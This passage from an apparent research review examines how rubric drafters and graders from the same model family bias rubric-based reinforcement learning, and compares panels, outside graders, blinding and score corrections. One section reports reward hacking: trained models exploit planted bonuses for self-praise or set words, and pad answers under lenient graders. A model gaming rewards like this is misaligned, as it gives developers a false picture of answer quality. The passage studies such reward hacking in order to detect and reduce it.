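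Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found the same distinction across 58 studies of faulty rewards. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger can stall or ruin it. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72 per cent on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of its training questions, compared with 76 per cent after training with correct rewards. In another, a model trained with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" reached only 0.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.6 per cent with a correct checker. The same study found that models did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time, so a tilt may do less harm if the grader applies it inconsistently.

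Many developers also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the simplest theory, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation, a reward lead of *d* eventually multiplies the odds of a habit by *e*<sup>*d*/*β*</sup>, where *β* is the strength of the penalty. With a lead of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.01, the setting Mahmoud and colleagues used, a habit found in 5 per cent of answers would spread to 89 per cent. With a penalty of 0.04, it would reach only 16 per cent. Because the division enlarges small leads, the same penalties would limit the habit's spread less under GRPO.

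*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves out the division, so groups with nearly equal rewards count for less than groups with more varied rewards. In the example above, the milder rubric would then have an eighth of the effect of A's original rubric. DAPO, another variant, skips groups in which every reward is the same, so it would not remove a lead of 0.05.

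### Weak and strong graders

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how grading errors build up during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts with rubrics from RubricHub, which several models drafted together. The weaker GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the answers every 25 steps but did not supply rewards. Of the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous check, the researchers counted as wrong only those that all three panel models rejected.

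The share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39 to 65 per cent under the weak grader and stayed between 15 and 21 per cent under the strong one. In science, it rose from 63 to 75 per cent with the weak grader and stayed between 19 and 28 per cent with the strong one. These figures cover only newly credited criteria, so they do not mean that most of the reward was undeserved. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain.

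The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the other grader, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims the answer never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. This leniency could favour a model family whose answers tend to mention a topic without making the exact point, but the researchers did not test this.

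They also found a warning sign that does not require a panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap stopped closing at about the point where the panel's scores peaked. However, the gap would not reveal a tilted rubric, because a model that had fully learned the tilt would also have a small gap.

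The strong grader wrongly gave credit less often, but it did not prevent the reversal described earlier. In medicine, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 per cent when it did not. In a separate count of majority votes on 432 prompts, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 prompts (70 per cent).

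The 78.4 per cent figure partly reflects the panel's instructions, which replaced the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to score conciseness and relevance as well as completeness, accuracy and safety. They also told it to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. The rubrics mostly left out the faults that these instructions penalise. The judges were all models, so the result does not show that human readers would prefer the untrained model by nearly four to one.

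The rubrics mostly lacked penalties for padding, irrelevance and false claims. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria that it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Its answers became 2.8 times as long. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

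The omissions may not explain all the padding. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* describes training on RubricHub criteria without a grader, by having a Qwen model imitate a copy of itself that could see the rubric. Scores on medical tests improved by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 5.9 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, but Qwen2.5-7B's best answers were about half as long as with GRPO. Because the whole training method changed, the comparison can't show how much of the padding was due to the grader. Removing the grader also wouldn't remove a drafter's preference from the criteria, which the copy reads directly.

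None of these results measures a drafter's preference for its own family, because the rubrics stayed the same and both training graders were OpenAI models scoring a Qwen model. Mahmoud and colleagues did test Qwen3-30B as a possible grader on Qwen2.5-7B's answers, and it wrongly credited 37.1 per cent of all medical criteria, compared with 10.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. This could be favouritism towards a related model, or Qwen3-30B could be a weak grader that passes too much. The researchers would have had to test it on another family's answers as well to tell which. They did not use it in training, so the study does not show how a same-family grader would have affected the model. They also trained only once in each configuration, so some differences between runs could be due to chance.

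### Rewards with a planted preference

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known preference to the reward and recorded when the model began to exploit it. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on scores from Qwen3.5-27B, and gave a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen habit. The bonus represents a bias in the grader, but it affects the reward as an extra criterion would, so the experiment also suggests what a needless criterion could do.

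| Training data | Rewarded habit | Association with good answers (odds ratio) | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

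The model never exploited the bonus for blessings on the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct or the bonus for format on HealthBench. The researchers think these habits were too rare for the model to discover in the time available.

The odds ratio compares how common a habit was among successful and unsuccessful answers in the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the habit was more common in successful answers. Within each dataset, the model exploited a habit sooner when the habit's ratio was higher, probably because training that rewarded good answers also reinforced the habits that came with them. The order was the same for bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. However, there are only six cases, and the pattern is less regular when the datasets are combined.

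Once exploitation began, most habits spread to at least another 40 per cent of answers within 100 steps. The format habit spread more slowly, probably because the small model could produce that format only 66 per cent of the time even when asked. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4. Routine testing could miss such damage. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a model, four of the six models that exploited a bonus did about as well as or better than those trained without one.

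Early in training, a model might exploit a family habit such as using headings, because models produce headings easily and good answers often have them. But Wang and colleagues did not plant a family habit, and even their smallest bonus was six times the 0.05 lead in the example above. Their supposedly unbiased grader also belonged to the same family as the trained model, so any preference it had for Qwen's style counted as quality.

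### Models that learn from their own criteria

A tilt could grow in a self-evolving system, because a model that has learned a habit from its own criteria then writes the next ones. EvoRubric uses a frozen copy of the starting model to screen criteria. To test this screening, Guan and colleagues had three annotators review the stored criteria for 20 medical prompts. At the end of training, 8 of 157 criteria (5 per cent) were invalid with screening, compared with 75 of 192 (39 per cent) without it. With screening, unsupported demands about style fell from 5.2 to 1.3 per cent of the criteria, and the annotators found no unsupported demands about length.

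The screening became less effective over time. Invalid criteria rose from 1 per cent after the first pass through the training data to 5 per cent after the fourth, and the share of criteria that were valid and added something new fell from 89 to 75 per cent. The screening might catch a demand for a table with no medical purpose, but it is less likely to catch a reasonable criterion that Qwen models happen to meet more often than other models do, because neither the frozen copy nor the annotators checked which families' answers would benefit.

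EvoRubric could also make a tilt hard to trace. The software deletes a stored criterion once all eight answers meet it, because the criterion no longer distinguishes between them. If that criterion rewarded headings, the model could keep using them after the criterion was gone, and a reviewer who read only the final rubric would not know why. Guan and colleagues also set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero.

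The annotators also compared final answers to 50 medical prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer. They preferred EvoRubric's answer on 21 prompts and the answer from a model trained with a separate Qwen drafter on 14, a difference that chance could easily explain. EvoRubric's answer was more concise on 27 prompts and less concise on 5, so learning from its own criteria did not make it more verbose than the other model. These comparisons measure quality but do not show whether the answers became more like those of other Qwen models.

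Guan and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4.1 replaced the separate Qwen3-8B drafter, with the same starting model and grader. This raised the HealthBench score from 39.5 to 42.3. A researcher could compare the two trained models' answers to see whether GPT's criteria moved one towards GPT's style and Qwen's criteria kept the other closer to Qwen's. Any difference might also arise because GPT-4.1 is the more capable drafter.

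Other systems check criteria against something outside the model. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) rewards the drafter for reasoning criteria that are linked to correct final answers. This would reject a criterion asking for headings unless headings tended to accompany correct answers, which can happen by coincidence. *EvoRubrics* (2026), a separate system with a similar name, rewards the drafter partly for agreeing with human-written rubrics. A version for data without human rubrics drops that reward, which removes the check on preferences shared across the model's own criteria.

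In *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, the drafter learns partly from pairs of newer and older answers. If the newer answer usually counts as the better one, the drafter could earn its reward by describing whatever had changed, including style. Gupta and Joshi describe a related failure in which a model's majority answer served as the answer key. In one run, reward accuracy fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. In another study, researchers prevented such a collapse by providing correct answers for a fifth of the problems, but only when they targeted which problems to label instead of choosing them at random.

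*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that, across 100 fixed prompts, the share of criteria that named a concrete expected value rose from 10.1 to 18.0 per cent during training. For a problem about a rectangle, a rubric from midway through training specified the substitution *y* = 24 − *x*. Specific criteria are easier to check, but this one could penalise an answer that used another valid method. If a drafter specifies the method that its own family usually uses, more precise criteria could also be more biased. The study did not measure whether this happened.

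The most direct check for family style used fixed rubrics. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) describes training a Qwen model to care for simulated dementia patients, with a larger Qwen model as grader. DeepSeek-V3.2 then rescored 2,000 of the trained model's conversations. The two graders' rankings correlated at 0.91, and the paper concludes that the model was unlikely to have exploited Qwen's preferences.

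That conclusion is too strong, because all the conversations came from the finished model. If training had given them all the same Qwen-like style, that style would not have affected their ranking. The graders also used the same rubrics, so both would have reproduced any tilt in the criteria. Among the largest disagreements, Qwen was slightly more lenient about patronising language, such as calling a patient "dear". The reported effect on final scores is below 0.05, but GRPO's division can magnify even a lead that small when answers are otherwise equal.

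No published study of a self-evolving system appears to have measured drift towards a model family's style. A researcher could measure this by training a classifier to recognise each family's writing, as Li and colleagues did for their student models, and applying it to answers saved throughout training. Wang and colleagues' monitoring agent also compared answers over time, and it detected all six cases of exploitation, while simpler monitors that read each step separately missed three. To isolate the drafter's influence, the researcher could train the same Qwen model twice with the same grader, once on criteria written by Qwen and once on criteria written by GPT, and check whether its answers became more recognisably Qwen in the first run than in the second.

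## Drafting and grading with several model families

A developer can use other model families to draft the rubric or to grade the answers. At either stage, one outside family can do the whole job or several families can share it. These four arrangements correct different biases.

| Arrangement | What it can reduce | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Another family drafts | Criteria that suit the trained model's own family | The grader's favouritism, plus the new drafter's preferences |
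| Several families draft and a model merges the drafts | The influence of any one drafter's preferences | Preferences and omissions that the drafters share, and those of the merging model |
| Another family grades | The grader's favouritism towards its own family | Any tilt in the rubric |
| A panel from several families grades | One grader's favouritism and random errors | Any tilt in the rubric, and mistakes that most of the panel makes |

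In the medicine example, X leads Y by 0.4 under A's rubric and trails by 0.4 under B's, so if A's developer had family B draft the rubric, the bias would reverse rather than disappear. Merging the two rubrics gives six criteria worth 14 points. X and Y each earn ten, so they tie at 0.71. Changing the grader would not change any of these scores, because the grader was already applying the criteria correctly.

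Merging rubrics can lower the scores of a family that took no part in the drafting. Suppose answer Z, from family C, gives the dose and frequency after a sentence of reassurance, without headings or caveats. It meets both factual criteria and none of the others. Z scores 0.6 under either original rubric but only 6/14, or 0.43, under the merged one, because it loses points for lacking the habits of two families instead of one.

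### How RubricHub merges its drafts

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present *RubricHub*, a collection of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics that several models drafted. They argue that any single model has blind spots and subjective preferences, and that merging drafts from different models "explicitly eliminates single-source bias".

First, models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each draft a candidate rubric. Each drafter sees the prompt, a reference answer and a list of principles, such as that each criterion should test only one thing. The instructions also require it to enforce formatting patterns that appear in the reference answer but not in the question. If the reference answer uses headings, the drafters are all supposed to reward headings, so their agreement is poor evidence that headings matter. The paper does not name the model that wrote the reference answers.

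A model then merges the drafts. It may combine two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing, and it keeps the higher weight. Any criterion listed by even one drafter therefore stays in the merged rubric, at the highest weight any drafter gave it. If GPT-5.1 gave headings 8 points and Gemini gave them 2, the merged rubric would give them 8 rather than the average of 5. The instructions do not cover criteria that conflict, such as "includes caveats" and "adds nothing extra".

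Li, Zhao and colleagues do not name the merging model either. They call it *M*, the symbol they also use for the drafters. If it is one of the drafters, it has to choose between its own wording and another drafter's.

In the last stage, a model compares two answers that scored highly under the candidate rubrics. It writes harder criteria that the better answer should meet and the worse one should fail, and the software adds them to the merged rubric without review by a model from another family. This stage could undo some of the benefit of merging. If the early rubrics reward headings, for example, the top-scoring answers will tend to have them, and the model looks for further strengths only in those answers.

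To test the stages, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B on rubrics from increasingly complete versions of the method. They measured the results on two medical benchmarks, HealthBench and LLMEval-Med.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 drafts alone | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| Adding principles and reference answers | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Adding other models' drafts and merging | 65.0 | 75.6 |
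| Adding harder criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Merging raised the scores by 1.2 and 1.5 points. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced single-model bias, but they measured only the trained model's performance. They did not check whether GPT-5.1's rubrics favoured GPT answers or whether merging reduced any such preference. The merged rubrics may have covered more, in which case merging several drafts from GPT-5.1 alone might have worked as well.

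A comparison with repeated drafts from one model is important because those drafts vary. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) compared three rubrics generated by the same method for each programming task. The three sets had almost the same average length and division of weight among broad qualities. Even so, scores for the same program varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with one rubric (standard deviations of 0.081 and 0.020).

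RubricHub's full training method also relies heavily on OpenAI's models. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model trained on the highest-scoring of six GPT-5.1 answers to each prompt. During reinforcement learning, GPT-OSS-120B graded the Qwen model's answers against rubrics that GPT-5.1 had helped to draft. Using related models for example answers, criteria and scores is close to the arrangement that produced preference leakage.

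Merging drafts from several models cannot add criteria that the drafting instructions rule out. RubricHub's drafters may assign weights only from 0 to 10, so they cannot deduct points for an error. Li, Zhao and colleagues left out penalties because the trained model scored 66.2 on HealthBench without them and 63.2 with them. They attribute the drop to graders' poor accuracy on negative criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues used RubricHub's rubrics, so the shortage of penalties for padding in their experiment may be partly due to this design choice, not only to a blind spot that GPT and Gemini share.

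### Several roles for one model

A developer can also get more varied criteria from a single model. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had one model draft criteria in five roles: user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. One of their example tasks is to analyze every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The ordinary rubric rewards listing them all, while the five-role rubric rewards acknowledging that this is impractical and limiting the scope.

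Fu and colleagues compared drafting in five roles with repeated ordinary drafting, a comparison RubricHub lacks. They used Qwen2.5-3B as both drafter and grader on RewardBench-2, which tests whether a grader prefers correct answers to wrong ones. Accuracy was 40.3 per cent with one ordinary draft, 43.9 with five ordinary drafts pooled, and 51.2 with the five roles. Repetition therefore accounts for about a third of the gain and the roles for the rest.

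The roles also helped in training. When GPT-4o drafted the rubrics, a small Qwen model trained on the five-role version outscored one trained on the best alternative rubrics by 1.7 points on a general test and 3.4 points on the hard part of HealthBench. These gains are larger than those RubricHub reports from merging, although the models and tests differ. Varied criteria may explain much of what Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute to using several model families.

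Fu and colleagues did not measure self-preference, and assigning the model different roles may do little to reduce it. The model drafts criteria in all five roles after seeing a sample answer that it wrote itself, so a habit in that answer can reach all five lists. The software then deletes a criterion only if its text exactly matches an earlier one, so a preference for headings would count three times if the model worded it differently in three roles. Fu and colleagues avoid having a model merge similar criteria because its choices could be biased, a precaution that RubricHub does not take. They suggest that agreement between roles can show that a criterion is important, but it can equally show that one model has a strong habit.

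### Graders from outside the family

Replacing the grader with one from another model family addresses a better-measured bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that graders favored their own family's medical answers. An outside grader would remove that advantage, although it might have other preferences.

It is less clear that an outside grader produces a better trained model. Li, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with several graders. The model scored 66.4 on HealthBench after training with Qwen3-235B as grader and 66.2 after training with GPT-OSS-120B. On LLMEval-Med, it scored 77.7 and 79.5, respectively. The same-family grader did no visible harm on HealthBench and possibly a little on LLMEval-Med.

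Differences among the Qwen graders were larger. Training with Qwen3-30B as the grader gave a HealthBench score of 62.3, and training with Qwen2.5-7B gave 60.3. Comparing the graders' verdicts with human ones might not have predicted this difference, because a 30-billion-parameter grader agreed with human verdicts on 940 criteria almost as well as the larger graders did.

The comparison measures only quality, so it could miss a drift towards Qwen's style. The OpenAI grader was also not fully independent, since it was related to one of the drafters. Li, Zhao and colleagues chose it because it was several times faster than Qwen3-235B.

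### Panels of graders

Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of the largest grader from each of five families, which decided each criterion by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio that measures undeserved passes for GPT-5's answers fell from about 20 with GPT-5 as the grader to 4.2 with the panel. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, it fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, none of the reductions was clearly larger than chance.

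GPT-5's vote alone cannot explain the remaining ratio of 4.2. A failed test counts as passed only if three of the five graders approve it, so at least two others must have made the same mistake each time. Those graders may share GPT-5's preferences, or GPT-5's errors may be hard for any grader to spot. Adding a sixth family would not help if its grader missed the same errors.

Pombal and colleagues also count the changes for Gemma and Llama as reductions in self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, Gemma's ratio fell from 1.03 to 0.41 and Llama's from 1.34 to 0.48. So Gemma's answers went from receiving about as much undeserved credit as unrelated models' answers to receiving much less. The panel was fairer to GPT-5's rivals in one respect, but it still gave some families more undeserved credit than others.

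The researchers' analysis does not support their conclusion that including high-quality graders does more to reduce self-preference than including more families. They related the size, number of families and average accuracy of all 2,497 possible panels of two to six graders to the average self-preference ratio of each panel's members. They used the members' ratios from grading alone, so the analysis does not show how biased a panel was after voting. Higher average accuracy was also associated with more self-preference. GPT-5 probably explains much of this association on LiveCodeBench, where it was the most accurate grader and by far the most biased.

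There is better evidence that weak members can make a panel less accurate. In *Autorubric*, a Gemini grader matched 60.4 per cent of the reference labels for chatbot answers, a GPT grader 51.0 per cent and a Llama grader 19.4 per cent. A majority vote of the three matched 57.1 per cent, so the developer would have paid for two more graders and got a less accurate result than Gemini gave alone. Each configuration ran only once, so chance may explain some of the difference.

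Averaging scores across a panel can cancel favouritism among the families on it, even if every grader is biased. Suppose five graders from different families each add 5 points to their own family's answers. Each of those families gains 1 point on average, so the gaps between them do not change. A family without a grader on the panel falls 1 point behind, so panels of well-known models could put a small developer's model at a disadvantage.

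### How independent the families are

Panels and merged drafts work best when their members make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 82 per cent, because both would be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, *κ* is 0.5.

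Goel and colleagues had nine graders judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered exam questions correctly. Each grader gave higher scores to models whose answers to a multiple-choice version of the questions resembled its own, including models from other families. The correlations between similarity and score, adjusted for the models' accuracy, ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. A grader from another developer can therefore still favour the model it scores. Goel and colleagues caution that they have not shown that similarity causes the higher scores.

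More capable models also make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this trend across 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern across 71 models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Sharing a developer raised the rate by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

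Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much such overlap weakens a panel. Nine graders from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

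Here *k* is the number of graders and *φ̄* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more graders could not raise the figure above 2.6. Even when all nine graders agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

Choosing graders from different families helped little. Graders' errors had an average correlation of 0.39 across families and about 0.44 within a family. The three most similar pairs each combined graders from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best grader from each family, the panel was equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. The full panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member, and on a second set of sentences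 it scored 6.5 points lower than its best member. However, a developer would need correct answers to know which grader was best.

These results weaken the case for using panels to improve accuracy more than the case for using them to counter family preference. Graders can make errors on the same questions and still each favour their own family, so a panel would keep the shared errors but could cancel the opposing preferences. Family also mattered more when Kohli had the graders choose between two answers, a task closer to scoring a model's output. The same-family correlation exceeded the cross-family one by 0.109 in that task, compared with 0.047 in the sentence task.

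Models from competing developers are alike partly because of how developers train them. Developers use much of the same public web text, from which models can learn the same errors and the same conventions about what a good answer contains. They also use distillation, which means training one model on another's output, as RubricHub did when it trained Qwen on GPT-5.1's answers. Pombal and colleagues think most models are probably related to some degree for these reasons, and note that how to measure the relationship is still an open question. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Distillation could explain this, but so could developers' similar training methods.

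Kim, Kohli and Goel and their colleagues studied wrong answers rather than missing criteria. If drafters' omissions overlapped as much as those wrong answers did, merging their rubrics would still help, but less than if the omissions were independent. Suppose two drafters each leave out half of the criteria that experts want. The merged rubric would lack 25 per cent of those criteria if the omissions were independent, and about 35 per cent if they had a correlation of 0.39.

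### The costs, and when to keep drafting in the family

An outside drafter may write a worse rubric. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang and colleagues kept GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and changed the drafter. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a grader can pick the correct one of two answers, accuracy was 78.7 per cent with rubrics from GLM-5.1 and 65.1 per cent with rubrics from Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. Their method of testing and revising criteria raised accuracy with Gemini's rubrics to 76.0 per cent, so a better procedure can make up most of the difference.

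A rubric may also work better with one grader than another. The EvoLM system in *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* (2026) trains its rubric drafter with a small Qwen grader. This training raised the Qwen grader's accuracy on RewardBench-2 by 19.8 points but an OLMo grader's by only 3.4. On JudgeBench, however, a Mistral grader gained 11.1 points, more than the Qwen grader did, so switching graders does not always reduce the benefit.

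A grader can benefit from rubrics that it drafted itself. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tested this on edited images, with rubrics drafted from examples of people's choices. With its own rubrics, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with people rose from 77.4 to 79.2 per cent, and GPT-5's rose from 73.8 to 77.5 per cent. The comparison doesn't show whether another family's rubrics would have helped more.

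An outside drafter may also favor its own family's habits. If GPT drafts the rubrics for a Qwen model, the model may learn GPT's habits without giving better answers. Under GRPO, this could change the model more than a bias toward Qwen's own habits would, because Qwen's answers probably vary more in how much they show GPT's habits than in how much they show Qwen's. But a different perspective can also be useful. When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on weaker models' labels, the strong models improved more on tasks where the strong and weak models had made different mistakes.

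Confidentiality may rule out some outside models. To have another company's model draft criteria, a developer has to send that company the prompts and sometimes the reference answers. If the outside model also grades, the developer has to send the answers of its unreleased model too. The developer can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but that limits the choice of models.

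Outside grading usually takes more model calls than outside drafting. A model can draft a rubric once per prompt, but a grader has to apply it to every new answer. With 16 answers, ten criteria and a separate call for each verdict, one grader makes 160 calls per prompt and a panel of five makes 800. Going from one drafter to five adds only four drafting calls per prompt, plus the work of merging the drafts.

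A drafter from the same family may be the better choice when drafters from other families are clearly weaker. A 14-point drop in accuracy, like the one between GLM and Gemini rubrics, would be a large loss to accept for removing a drafter effect of unknown size. Using the same family is easier to justify if an official answer already determines most of what the rubric should reward, because the drafter then has less room to add its preferences. The developer can still use a capable grader from another family, which removes the better-documented bias.

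The choice is different when the rubric will rank a developer's model against its rivals, because a bias of a point or two could change the order. In that case, it is worth using a drafter unrelated to any of the competing models, even at some loss of accuracy. If no such drafter is available, the developer can have several model families each draft several rubrics for a sample of prompts, and report the ranking under each family's rubrics.

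## Blinded review and human checks of drafted criteria

A developer who keeps drafting or grading within one model family can still withhold information that might bias the result. They can do this at three points, only one of which researchers have tested well.

| Type of blinding | Hidden information | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Grader blinding | Which model wrote each answer | Several experiments compare grading with and without names |
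| Drafter blinding | Which models the rubric will score, and what they answered | No published study appears to measure its effect on family preference |
| Reviewer blinding | Who or what drafted the rubric | No published test appears to exist, but related studies show how model suggestions sway people |

### What hiding names achieves

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight graders favoured their own medical answers without seeing any names. The researchers then had them rank the answers to 200 of the questions again, this time showing which model wrote each answer. The average bias fell by about 8 per cent, from 1.24 places to 1.15 (change −0.094, 95 per cent interval −0.148 to −0.040), so the names did not cause the favouritism. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest drop, 0.24 places, but only Claude Opus 5's drop of 0.11 remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for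 testing eight graders.

Telling a grader directly that a piece of work is its own has the opposite effect. In the story experiment by Chae and colleagues, all ten graders gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own. The difference may arise because a grader can use a model name to favour itself only if it knows the name is its own. Names also carry reputations, which can work for or against a model.

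*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's reputation had a large effect on graders' choices. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models each wrote a blog post for each of ten titles, then chose the best of the three posts for each title, with the posts labelled correctly, labelled falsely or unlabelled. The table shows how often two of the graders chose their own posts.

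| Label on the grader's own posts | Gemini chose them (%) | Claude chose them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 45.3 | 46.7 |
| "Gemini" | 11.3 | 18.5 |
| "Claude" | 51.4 | 60.0 |

The posts were the same in every row, so the labels caused the swings, although ten titles are too few for precise estimates. Both graders avoided posts labeled as Gemini's, and Gemini did so even when the label was true. Hiding names takes little effort and prevents this kind of error, but the medical results show that it leaves most self-preference in place.

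### Why an unnamed answer still reveals its author

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five models had written a text. It was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Much of the signal came from word choice, but the patterns survived when another model rewrote, translated or summarised the text, so they must also be in the content.

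A grader can react to such patterns even if it cannot name the author. In the medicine example, a rubric that rewards headings and caveats gives answer X points for them whether or not anyone knows who wrote it, so blinding the grader cannot reduce the drafter effect.

### Removing style from the answers

Li and colleagues tested whether rewriting answers would reduce preference leakage. A Qwen model rewrote the student models' answers to remove their style, formatting or characteristic wording, one feature at a time. The table shows the leakage scores.

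| Generators, also used as graders | Original (%) | Without style (%) | Without formatting (%) | Without wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Gemini | 17.5 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama and Gemini | 18.8 | 14.6 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
| GPT and Llama | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Removing style nearly halved the leakage score for GPT and Gemini but lowered it by less than a quarter for Llama and Gemini. Changing the wording removed over a third of the leakage between GPT and Gemini, although Li and colleagues call the effect of wording minor. They did not remove style, formatting and wording all at once, so the remaining 9.0 per cent may still include some effects of formatting and wording.

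Smaller edits can also help. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had models answer multiple-choice questions about long texts and explain their choices. Each grader then compared its answer with a rival's, after another model had replaced two words in the grader's explanation with synonyms. When the grader's answer was wrong and the rival's was right, Mistral-Small-24B chose the right answer 33.5 per cent of the time after the edit, up from 26.8 per cent. Kimi-K2 improved from 28.8 to 32.2 per cent. Human annotators compared 500 explanations before and after the edit and saw no difference in quality.

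With the edits, accuracy across all pairs with one right answer rose for six of the nine graders and fell for three, with the largest drop, 2.8 points, for DeepSeek-V3. A more thorough disguise, in which the grader rewrote the other model's explanation in its own style, made the grader favour its own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng suggest that without a difference in style, the grader chose the answer it agreed with.

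Some of the bias in this task may not have been favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues retested three graders on the same set of reading questions, using another model's wrong answer as the baseline. Llama 4 Scout's self-preference fell from 35.3 to 6.5 points, and that of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B fell below zero. The synonyms may therefore have helped those two graders for some other reason. But graders in Mahbub and Feng's study reacted more to edits of their own answers than to edits of other models' answers, which suggests that authorship mattered.

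Rewriting answers can remove only part of a rubric's bias. If a developer strips the headings from answer X, its score under A's rubric drops from 1.0 to 0.8, while Y's stays at 0.6. The scores under B's rubric do not change, so the drafter effect falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The remaining 0.6 comes from caveats and directness, which the developer cannot remove without changing what the answers say. Replacing a few words with synonyms would not change any of these scores.

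### Correcting the scores

In a separate test by Li and colleagues, paraphrasing did not help. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared and kept those that included an answer from a model trained on GPT-4's output, such as Vicuna. They then measured "error bias", which is how often a grader wrongly favours that model's answer minus how often it wrongly rejects it. For example, if a grader wrongly favours the answer in 30 per cent of the pairs it should lose and wrongly rejects it in 12 per cent of the pairs it should win, the error bias is 18 points.

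| Method | Error bias (points) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the grader about the bias | 18.3 |
| Reasoning step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all pairs | 20.7 |
| Corrections based on similar held-out pairs | 7.3 |

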